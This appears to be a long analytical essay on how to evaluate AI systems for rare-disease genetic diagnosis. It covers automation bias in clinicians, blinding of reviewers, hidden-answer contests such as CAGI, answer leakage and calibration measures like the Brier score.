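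Of the 3,347 neurological and neuromuscular families in Solve-RD who were still unsolved in early 2023, 134 (4.0%) had a diagnosis three years later. A new tool tested on those families in 2026 could therefore have a yield of about 4%, close to the Boston model's 4.8%, without being any better than the people and programs already at work. Even a difference of a few months can matter, because in the Talos programme patients were diagnosed an average of 32 days after new evidence appeared in a public database.

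A study of patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for exceptionally difficult cases, compared language models with doctors. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that the models identified the final diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of cases, against 5.6% for the historical clinical review. The models were used after that review, so some of the difference may reflect medical knowledge gained in between.

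A fair test would set a cutoff date and allow every method only the databases and papers available by then. ClinVar keeps dated releases, so researchers could still run a standard program on the 376 cases using the release that was current when the model analyzed them. A human comparison is harder to arrange afterwards, because experts can't forget what they have since learned. It would be better to recruit a fresh team at the start and have it work in parallel with the model.

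Each method should also start from the same data. An analyst had already removed the common variants from the table given to the Boston model, so comparing it with a program that had to start from the full file would partly measure the analyst's work. Reviewers should not know which method made a proposal, and the same definition of a diagnosis should apply to every method.

The number of candidates that reviewers check must also be equal. The Talos team compared its program with Exomiser on the same cases. The two found similar numbers of known diagnoses when reviewers could check every candidate Exomiser ranked. Talos found clearly more when reviewers could check only Exomiser's top five, and its lead grew when they could check only the first. The programs also found different variants, which a comparison of totals would not show, so Microsoft recommends using them together.

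A comparison of two methods depends on the cases that only one of them solves. Suppose a standard program found 14 of the Boston model's 18 diagnoses and three that the model had missed. The totals would be 18 and 17, but only four cases would favor the model and three the program, a difference that could easily be chance. If the program solved nothing that the model had missed, the model would need at least six diagnoses that the program had missed for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a standard paired test. If the program solved one case that the model had missed, the model would need eight. Outside doctors or researchers had already solved seven of the 18 cases without the model. Nobody has yet checked whether a standard program would have found the other 11 diagnoses.

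## How a proposal influences the people who judge it

Reviewers usually read a proposal before judging it. After reading a report that names a gene, links it to the symptoms and cites papers, they may interpret the patient's file differently.

*Anchoring* occurs when an explanation encountered early influences later judgement. The explanation can come from a colleague, an old referral letter, a computer or the reviewer's own first impression. For example, a reviewer who can't set aside a referring doctor's guess is anchored. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, whether the suggestion arrives early or late. A reviewer shows this bias if they decide that a variant is harmless, then reverse that decision only because a model rates the variant as harmful.

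Experiments can separate anchoring from automation bias. To test for anchoring, researchers vary whether people see the advice before or after forming a view. To test whether machines have a special influence, they attribute the same advice to different sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally, so some of what researchers call automation bias is probably ordinary deference to advice.

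### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The clearest measurement comes from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

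*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented case descriptions, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose what to do next. Some estimates were deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
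|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helps, but by different amounts in the two studies. The written cases may have been easier, since residents could already read what the image showed, and an absurd risk estimate would stand out. In a third study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times.

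These percentages don't carry over to everyday practice, because the mammogram suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Experience may also protect reviewers less in unsolved genetic cases. A senior radiologist can compare a suggestion with thousands of remembered mammograms, but nobody has seen many patients with *HSPB8* muscle disease, and there is no established case of vitiligo caused by *S1PR1*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system as its answers become harder to check.

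What a proposal leaves out can also mislead the people who judge it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. A geneticist whose report names four variants may likewise pay less attention to the thousands of others in the table, though nobody measured this in the Boston study.

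### Faulty advice from language models

A language model's written argument gives reviewers more to check than a bare rating does, but it may also be more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions on three cases. About 70% of both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, and the physicians exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

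Wrong advice still influenced these physicians after the course. The course may have reduced that influence, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap between the scores combines the harm from wrong advice with any help the other physicians got from correct advice. The harm alone is probably smaller than the gap.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned physicians to internet search alone or to search plus RaDaR, a model trained on rare-disease cases. Seventy-six physicians finished the trial, each with five cases. Those with RaDaR diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Nobody planted errors in RaDaR's advice, so any bad advice was the model's own.

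The physicians also rated their confidence. When physicians using RaDaR were wrong, they reported high or very high confidence 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% in the other group. Physicians using RaDaR made fewer wrong diagnoses overall, but more of their answers were both wrong and confident (60 of 180, or 33%, against 39 of 200, or 20%, without it). Giving reviewers a model could therefore make their confidence a less reliable sign that a diagnosis is correct.

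People often make the same mistake without seeing a wrong suggestion, so it is easy to overestimate the suggestion's influence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this influence in 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions during every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

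The display therefore accounts for about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and that difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason to run a larger, independent trial. The design is still good, and it includes a baseline that most studies of this question lack.

Some results are more reassuring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with an explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own, and most of all if that answer came with an explanation. *DiagLink* (2026),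 a study of another diagnostic system, reports no noticeable anchoring and much higher trust in correct diagnoses than in wrong ones, but it used only 12 cases.

Physicians can also trust a model too little. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation, which the trial did not test, is that physicians anchored on their own first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Brownstein at first disbelieved the *S1PR1* proposal, and a less curious reviewer might not have investigated it further.

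### The PreA trial and what its test could detect

One large trial in working clinics found no sign that doctors were copying an AI system. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report before meeting the patient.

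The researchers then checked whether a statistical classifier could distinguish notes doctors wrote after reading a PreA report from notes they wrote without one. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect (*P* = 0.81). They also compared the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant difference.

This test would probably have detected doctors pasting in the chatbot's text, or a general shift towards certain diagnoses, but it was much less able to detect occasional influence. Suppose a PreA report changed the diagnosis in a share *x* of the assisted consultations, and every changed note carried an obvious trace. With equal numbers of assisted and unassisted notes, the best possible classifier would label a share 1/2 + *x*/2 of them correctly. If *x* were 5%, that would be 52.5%, hardly better than the 50%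 expected from guessing. Real changes would be even harder to detect, because a wrong diagnosis of asthma reads just like a correct one.

The test also did not separate good advice from bad, so it can't show what doctors did when PreA was wrong. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's note in 66.7% of the cases compared. In most of the others the specialist had written no diagnosis, and open disagreement was rare. Agreement may mean that doctors followed the report, or that doctors and PreA each recognised a common illness. The control patients had no hidden PreA reports to provide a baseline like the one from the Spanish study's hidden suggestions.

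Sixty-three of the 111 specialists named PreA's preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, which suggests that the diagnoses affected at least some decisions. The trial is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weak evidence about how a model's argument influences a reviewer who spends an afternoon with it. The specialists could also question and examine the patient minutes after reading the report, whereas someone reviewing an old genetic case often has only the file that the model has already read.

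### When an earlier diagnosis shapes the model's input

Doctors can anchor the model as well, because it works from their symptom lists and notes, and some of the Boston packets also named an earlier clinical diagnosis. A doctor who suspects a muscle disease examines the muscles closely, so the symptom list will include many muscle findings and may omit a mild skin or heart problem. If the suspicion was wrong, the model starts from a description that favours it. If the model then names a muscle-disease gene, its proposal seems to confirm the doctor's view but partly repeats it.

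Language models may also be prone to this kind of error. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes tests in which two Toronto researchers, Wang and Redelmeier, gave models short clinical scenarios designed to trigger ten human biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded.

If a patient's record named the final diagnosis, Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR only the text before the first mention, so that the doctors' conclusion wouldn't give away the answer. But a doctor's suspicion can affect the record long before anyone writes it down, for example through the choice of scans. In the records of patients with several visits, each new imaging or procedure entry raised by about 15% the odds that RaDaR would switch from a wrong answer to the right one. The scan results must explain some of this, and the doctor's reason for ordering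 the scan may explain some too.

A second result is hard to interpret for the same reason. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, RaDaR's accuracy was 66.9% with the full text of the records and 35.1% with only coded symptom terms. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to details that the coding lost or got wrong. The full text may also contain more hints about what the doctors were thinking, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

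Some evidence suggests that RaDaR did more than repeat the doctors' suspicions. For 61% of 113 patients with several visits, its list of up to ten diseases included the final diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. One patient had had an overgrowth of fatty tissue for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR proposed a disorder of the gene *PIK3CA* from the record of the first visit. The doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a test on the affected tissue later supported it. Even so, doctors may have suspected some of the other diseases before writing them down.

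In the Spanish simulation, the assistant's only input was the conversation, so the doctor controlled nearly all the information it received. A doctor who suspected heart disease would ask about chest pain, the assistant would base its suggestion on the answers, and that suggestion might then reassure the doctor. The doctor's control over the information may be one reason doctors so often made the same mistakes as the assistant, even when they couldn't see its suggestions.

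A team can check whether the model's proposal depends on the earlier diagnosis by running each packet with and without that diagnosis and seeing whether the proposal changes. The check takes six to ten minutes per case and needs almost no specialist time. It can't correct a one-sided symptom list. For that, someone who doesn't know the earlier diagnosis would have to code the notes again or, better, examine the patient.

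### How seeing the confidence score could inflate diagnoses

The Boston reviewers saw the model's confidence score with each proposal. On solved cases, the score averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown. OpenAI cautions that the scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 did not mean an 85% chance of being right.

The reviewers' experience with the model may have led them to trust the scores more than they should have. The team had watched the model do well on solved cases before moving on to unsolved ones, where only a small share of its proposals has led to a diagnosis. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also saw a run of correct answers before the wrong ones began.

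A model's high score could affect a variant's classification through the criteria that call for judgement. Suppose a variant meets one strong criterion and one supporting criterion under the ACMG/AMP rules. With the usual prior of 0.10, the probability that it causes disease is 0.81, which makes it a variant of uncertain significance. The reviewer must decide whether the patient's features are specific enough to the disease to count as a second supporting criterion. If the reviewer says yes, the probability rises to 0.90 and the variant becomes likely pathogenic. A reviewer who has just seen a score of 90 might say yes more readily. The score probably already reflects the same features, so the reviewer would in effect be counting them twice.

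Even a little leniency could matter, because wrong proposals far outnumber correct ones. If the model made 750 proposals and about 730 were wrong, accepting 1% of the wrong ones would add about seven false diagnoses, compared with the 18 diagnoses the study reported. Reviewers may well accept far fewer than 1%, since most wrong proposals conflict with plain facts, such as a healthy parent carrying the same variant.

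Having two reviewers helps less if both have seen the same score. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, and others only after recording their own. Those who saw them from the start agreed more with one another, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55 against 0.49. But they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong, so their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right.

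If two reviewers each wrongly accept 10% of bad proposals, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same bad proposal 1% of the time. If a shared score led the second reviewer to accept half of the bad proposals that the first had accepted, that figure would rise to 5%. The Boston team settled disagreements by discussion, which would not expose an error that both reviewers had made for the same reason.

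Laboratory confirmation guards well against errors that a DNA test can expose. Confirming the 22q11.2 deletion left reviewers little to judge, but they still had to decide whether Kyra's *HSPB8* variant explained her illness. The safeguard would be stronger if the laboratory also classified the variant without seeing the model's report or the reviewers' conclusion. OpenAI does not say whether this happened.

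Outsiders had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, so the model's confidence scores could have swayed the decision in at most the other 11. If all 11 were wrong, the yield would fall from 4.8% to 1.9%. That is very unlikely, but one or two errors would be much less surprising.

A low score could also have led reviewers to dismiss a correct proposal too quickly. Laboratory confirmation would not catch this error, because rejected variants are not sent to the laboratory.

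### Blinding the reviewers

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists accepted the AI's flagged findings 71% of the time if they saw the flags from the start and 65% of the time if they had to answer first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Judging first took no longer on average, although the study was too small to rule out a modest delay.

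The drawback of answering first is that people stick to what they have written. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they probably missed useful corrections. The order may matter less with language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

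A geneticist can't form an independent view of 10,000 variants before opening the model's report, since avoiding that work is the reason for using a model. But a colleague could pass on only the patient's file and the name of the proposed variant, and the geneticist could decide which ACMG/AMP criteria the variant meets before reading the model's argument. The geneticist would still know that the model chose the variant, but the model's reasoning wouldn't shape how they read the evidence. They would have to search the literature unaided, which could add hours to a difficult case, and they might miss a paper like the one supporting the *S1PR1* proposal.

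Hiding the confidence score is easier. A coordinator could use the scores to set the review order without showing them to the reviewers. Reviewers might still guess that everything they receive has a high score, so the coordinator would need to include some low-scoring proposals too. The argument for each proposal would also have to be rewritten or left out, because a confident tone can reveal the score. Hiding that a proposal came from an AI system is also possible, but the experiment that labeled identical advice as coming from an "AI" or an "expert" suggests that this alone would do little.

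Without the argument, reviewers would lose their quickest way to find a misread paper. But explanations do not reliably prevent automation bias, as Liu and colleagues note, and can increase trust in wrong answers. Showing the argument only after the reviewer has recorded a classification would keep most of its value, particularly if the reviewer had to give a reason for any later change.

A team could measure how often reviewers are fooled by mixing in decoys, which are variants the team knows are not the cause, such as harmless ones from solved cases. Each decoy would come with a persuasive argument that the model has written on request. If reviewers accept four of 50 decoys, their false-acceptance rate is about 8%, with a 95% interval from 2 to 19%. For the team to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to reject about 300 decoys without a mistake. That would take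 24 hours at the 4.8 minutes per variant that the European Solve-RD project needed, or 300 hours at an hour per variant.

Decoys also change the mix of cases, and reviewers who expect tricks may become stricter with real proposals. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined a similar concern in a study that gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. The team should therefore mix correct answers from solved cases with the decoys, so that reviewers can't do well by rejecting everything. It must also keep all decoys out of patients' records.

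The most thorough remedy is to use adjudicators who did not write the model's instructions or read its reports. Cusacovich and colleagues had three family doctors grade the diagnoses without knowing whether the physician had seen the AI's suggestions. For the Boston study, outside geneticists could classify the 18 accepted variants, mixed with 18 that the reviewers had rejected, without seeing the scores. At four hours per file, each adjudicator would need 144 hours, or nearly four weeks. Laboratories often classify the same variant differently, so the adjudicators would probably reverse a few decisions even if the original reviewers had been unbiased. A second group of adjudicators who see the scores would show how many reversals to expect from ordinary disagreement.

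For new cases, the team could run an easier experiment. At least two people already review every candidate, so the team could show the score to one of them, chosen at random, and hide it from the other until both have recorded their classifications. The team could then compare the evidence points each reviewer awards. This would use every candidate, so it could show fairly soon whether reviewers award more points after seeing a high score. Comparing only accepted diagnoses would take years because there are so few.

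## What can be scored before the answer is known

Hiding the confidence scores from reviewers makes their verdicts more reliable, but many proposals will stay unresolved for years no matter who reviews them. Meanwhile, a team can learn about the system that generated them by testing it on other cases whose answers the team has hidden, and by examining the probabilities it gives. Reviewers in other sciences also rate how novel or plausible a proposal looks, which is separate from whether it is right.

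### The Rare Genomes challenge

In a *hidden-answer test*, the organisers know the answers but withhold them from the system. A carefully designed example is the 2021 contest that Stenton and colleagues ran as part of the sixth round of CAGI, a series of prediction contests. Its 30 families came from the Rare Genomes Project, a sequencing study that families can join directly.

The teams first received 35 solved families to practise on, with the causal variants marked. The test set had 14 solved families and 16 unsolved ones, but the teams did not know this. A team that knew a family was solved could have named its best candidate however weak the evidence, because it would have known, as a clinic never does, that there was an answer.

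The organisers also had to stop the teams from looking up the answers. Besides delaying their publication, they chose solved families whose causal variants were not yet listed as disease-causing in ClinVar or HGMD, another mutation database. For example, the program Exomiser missed a causal variant in the gene *KMT2D* because its prediction software rated the variant as unlikely to be harmful. The variant has since appeared in ClinVar, and Exomiser automatically promotes variants listed there, so it would now rank this one near the top and solve the case without being any better at judging unfamiliar variants.

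For each patient, a team could list up to 100 candidates, each with a probability that it was the cause. An assessor who did not know who had made which entry scored 52 models from the 16 teams. One score gave 100 points if the true variant was in the top five and 50 if it was sixth to tenth, falling to 5 points for a place between 51st and 100th. Another score, the F-measure, used the stated probabilities. It combines precision with *recall*, the share of true causes that the model found:

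F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Moon, a commercial program from Invitae, was the best entry by rank. It put the true variant in the top five for 13 of the 14 families and first for nine. With a probability cut-off of 0.88, it returned 14 candidates, nine of them correct, so its precision, recall and F-measure were all 0.64. After seeing the answers, the assessor chose the best cut-off for each model, which a clinic could not do.

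Some cases were much harder than others. Forty-six of the 52 models ranked one family's *FGFR2* variant in their top five, but only three ranked another family's *KCND2* variant that high. The *KCND2* patient's mother had not given DNA, so nobody could show that the mutation was new rather than inherited. OMIM also did not yet link the gene to a disease, so programs that considered only OMIM's disease genes could not find the variant.

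A score of 13 out of 14 families is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 99.8%. The best of 52 entries was probably also lucky. If ten of the models would each find 70% of causes in the long run, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them scored 13 or more would be 39%.

### New diagnoses in two unsolved families

The organisers reviewed the leading teams' candidates for the 16 unsolved families and reached two diagnoses. In one family, eight models from three teams ranked a new mutation in *TCF4* first or second. The project's analysts had noticed this variant but set it aside because the patient lacked the typical features of Pitt-Hopkins syndrome, the disorder it causes. After the contest they contacted the family again and learned that the patient did have abnormal breathing patterns, which fit the syndrome.

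People who look for a symptom with a gene already in mind are more likely to find it, so the laboratory evidence was important. The team sequenced the patient's RNA, the working copies cells make of their genes, and found that about 20% of the fragments skipped a section of *TCF4*.

In the other family, only one team, enGenome, proposed the right answer. The patient had inherited a damaging *ASNS* variant from the mother and a six-base deletion from the father, deep in a non-coding part of the same gene. Four models from other teams listed the mother's variant but not the father's, and one faulty copy of the gene is not enough to cause this disease. RNA sequencing showed that the father's deletion also disrupted the gene's RNA. The family is now pursuing treatment with asparagine, which the patient's cells can't make properly.

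Two diagnoses in 16 families is a yield of 12.5%. The yield would probably be lower among ordinary unsolved cases, because two geneticists had picked these 16 families as likely to have a single-gene cause and every family had supplied both parents' DNA.

Most of the other candidates failed basic checks. Moon performed best on the solved families, but its top-ranked candidate in one unsolved family was a *GRIK2* variant that the patient's healthy mother also carried. The dominant form of *GRIK2* disease comes from new mutations in a different part of the protein, and the recessive form requires two faulty copies, but this patient had only one.

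As soon as a system delivers its proposals, a team can count how many name a variant that a healthy parent carries, or one too common to cause a rare disease, without knowing the correct diagnosis. A high count is a good reason to distrust the system, but a low count is weaker evidence in its favour, because a system could pass every check and still name the wrong gene.

### Why success on solved cases transfers poorly

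The Boston team tested its model on solved cases before turning to unsolved ones. According to OpenAI, the model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases with various rare conditions, and the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In another 15 cases with long-read sequencing, it identified the right gene in all 15 and both faulty copies in 12.

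Across the first two sets, the model found the cause in 93 of 108 cases (86%), compared with a yield of 4.8% on the unsolved cases. Most of that difference may not reflect a loss of skill, because many of the unsolved cases may have had no cause that anyone could find. But 86% probably overestimates how often the model finds the cause in unsolved cases where it can be found.

One reason is that the team used the same solved cases to refine its instructions to the model. Correcting a mistake on one of these cases could raise the score on that set without improving performance on new cases. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, provide a way to estimate how large this effect can be. They developed liteOdyssey, a written diagnostic procedure that a language model follows using medical databases. A second model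 criticised each attempt on 50 published cases, and clinicians decided which changes to the procedure to accept.

The team also tested liteOdyssey on 320 cases from the same collection that were held out from this process. The published totals imply that the system ranked the correct disease first in 66% of the 50 development cases and 54% of the 320 others. But the same model without the procedure or databases scored 42% and 33%, so the development cases were easier. Tuning seems to explain only about three points of the 12-point gap. The effect of tuning in Boston could be larger or smaller, and OpenAI reports no held-out set on which to measure it.

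Solved cases are also more likely than unsolved ones to involve a known gene and a typical illness, and language models do best on diseases in their training data. Nguyen and colleagues report that one system scored only 7.0% on diseases missing from its training data. A second system, which looked information up, reached 13.8% on the same diseases, still far below the first system's score on diseases it had been trained on.

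### Patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network

Patients who received a diagnosis only after specialists had failed to find one are a closer match to unsolved cases, and the Undiagnosed Diseases Network has many of them. Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) studied 90 from the network's Vanderbilt site in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*. Half had been ill for more than 7.6 years before their evaluation ended. The team gave each patient's clinical summary to GPT-4o and to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Two physicians graded the lists without knowing which model had produced them.

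GPT-4o's list contained the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3%; 95% confidence interval 7.8 to 21.9%), against five (5.6%) for the physicians' earlier clinical review. Shyr and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (*P* = 0.001), but their test treats 5.6% as an exact figure, although it also comes from only 90 patients. The result of a paired test would depend on how many of the physicians' five diagnoses GPT-4o also found. *P* would be 0.016 if it found all five and 0.14 if it found none.

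The study included only patients who eventually received a diagnosis, so the 13.3% applies only to cases that turned out to be solvable. If only a third of a clinic's undiagnosed patients had a findable cause, a model with the same skill would name it for 4 to 5% of all the undiagnosed patients. Patients who are still undiagnosed may also be harder to diagnose.

Both models date from 2024. In 2026, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, a newer model that now has successors too. They used 515 of the network's patients from 15 sites, again all with a later diagnosis. The model ranked the correct disease first for 16.7% of patients without any aids and for 20.4% with a version of liteOdyssey adapted to such patients. Physicians graded a sample of the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. They estimated that the exact diagnosis appeared somewhere in the answer for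 26.6% of patients without liteOdyssey and 31.8% with it. The closest equivalent to the 26.6% is GPT-4o's 13.3%, so accuracy may have roughly doubled, although the patients were not the same.

The choice of cases affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that three leading models each correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 cases, each of a different disease.

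| Cases | System | Correct disease first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rare orthopaedic diseases | ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| 1,243 cases from public collections | GPT-5.4 with liteOdyssey | 59.3% |
| The same 1,243 cases | GPT-5.4 alone | 26.5% |
| 515 network patients | GPT-5.3 with liteOdyssey | 20.4% |
| The same 515 patients | GPT-5.3 alone | 16.7% |

Someone must also decide what counts as a correct answer. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* notes that published results vary widely even for the same input data, and suggests that subjective judgements about matching may partly explain this. On one public collection of 370 cases, liteOdyssey got 217 right when another language model judged the matches, and 207 when the disease's catalogue number had to match exactly.

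A more serious problem is that the answer key can contain unconfirmed hypotheses. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes a test on 72 of the network's cases, of which only 26 had an established diagnosis. For the other 46, a genetic counsellor compared the AI's answer with the specialists' leading hypothesis, so those scores measure agreement with the specialists. If the specialists were wrong and the AI found the true cause, it would lose marks.

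### Leaked answers and tests split by date

The answer to a test case may have been in a model's training data. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 4,917 patients described in 706 journal articles. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, so its training data could have included many of those articles. But GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in only 19.9% of cases, so if it was trained on the articles, it had not memorised them well enough to gain much.

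Searching probably carries the greater risk of leaking answers. Most of the public cases in the liteOdyssey study came from the same collection of journal reports, and the system could search PubMed, an index of medical articles, and OMIM, which summarises them. For some patients, a search might find the article describing their own case. liteOdyssey raised accuracy by 33 percentage points on the public cases and by about four on the network's private patients. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues attribute the lower scores on network patients to more complex illnesses. That is surely part of the explanation, but leaked answers could also have widened the gap.

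The Boston model also searched the literature, and its variant table included ClinVar classifications. For a solved case, a classification might exist only because the laboratory had submitted that patient's result to ClinVar. OpenAI does not say whether the team removed such entries before testing the model.

Models may have seen public test cases in training. For this reason, *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* used private records from 90 of the Vanderbilt patients. Another defence is a *date-split test*, which uses only answers published after the model's training data end and blocks later publications from the model's searches.

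Babaei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAIL*, built such a test for chemistry. They collected 101 papers published after GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and gave the model each paper's research question and a short survey of earlier work. The model could search only records from 2023 or earlier, and the team removed the target papers and any other versions of them from the results. A separate program then scored how closely the model's hypothesis matched the published one.

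Even with these precautions, the research questions can hint at the answers, because people who had read each paper wrote its question. The scores also measure recovery of a known idea rather than originality, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge, so a hypothesis better than the published one would score badly.

In genetics, the search cutoff date also determines which ability the test measures. The first paper linking *GNB1* to disease appeared in May 2016, while the Hong Kong laboratory was still working on a patient with that disorder. With an April 2016 cutoff, a system would have to work out the link from basic biology. With a June cutoff, it would only have to find the new paper and apply it to the patient, which is what reanalysis usually requires.

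Neither version of that test works for today's models, because their training data run long past 2016 and blocking a search does not remove what a model has already learned. The organisers need recent answers, which are scarce, and some of these become too old to use with each new model. A team can avoid the problem by recording proposals today and scoring them as answers arrive, since an answer nobody has yet can't leak. At first, though, many outcomes will be censored because their answers are not yet known.

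### Calibration and the Brier score

A hospital that receives a proposal with a stated probability of 70% needs to know whether to take the number literally. A system has good *calibration* if about 70% of the proposals it rates at 70% turn out to be right, and the same holds at every other probability. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right proposals higher scores than wrong ones, and a system can be good at either without being good at the other.

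The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both. For each proposal, take the stated probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the proposal was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then square the difference and average over all *n* proposals:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose three systems each assess the same ten proposals, of which two are right.

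| System | Probability given to the two right proposals | Probability given to the eight wrong ones | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.29 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| C | 70% | 5% | 0.02 |

System A discriminates perfectly, rating both correct proposals above the eight wrong ones, but it gives each of those eight a 60% chance of being right. System B gives every proposal 20%, so it doesn't discriminate at all, but it gets a better Brier score than A because exactly 20% of the proposals are right. A hospital might still prefer A, because it could find both answers by testing A's two top-rated proposals, but it shouldn't rely on A's percentages.

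Overstating a proposal's probability also worsens the expected Brier score. If a proposal has probability *q* of being right and the system assigns it *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. When *q* is 30%, assigning 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and assigning 90% gives 0.57. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. The F-measure in the CAGI contest is not proper, because it depends only on which proposals fall above the cut-off.

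Brier scores are easy to misread when right answers are rare. If one proposal in 40 is right, a system that gives every proposal a probability of zero scores 0.025, which looks excellent even though its forecasts are useless. A fair comparison is with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, here 2.5%, and scores 0.024. A system has shown some skill only if its score is lower than that.

Some calibration errors are visible before any answer is known. If only one variant causes a patient's disease, the probabilities for all the candidates should add up to no more than 1. In the CAGI contest, entries listed an average of 65 candidates per patient with an average probability of 0.38, which implies about 25 causes per patient, when there were usually one or two. Taken together, the entries could not have scored better than about 0.13, even if every list had included one correct candidate.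 Giving each of the 65 candidates a probability of 1 in 65 would have earned a better score, 0.015.

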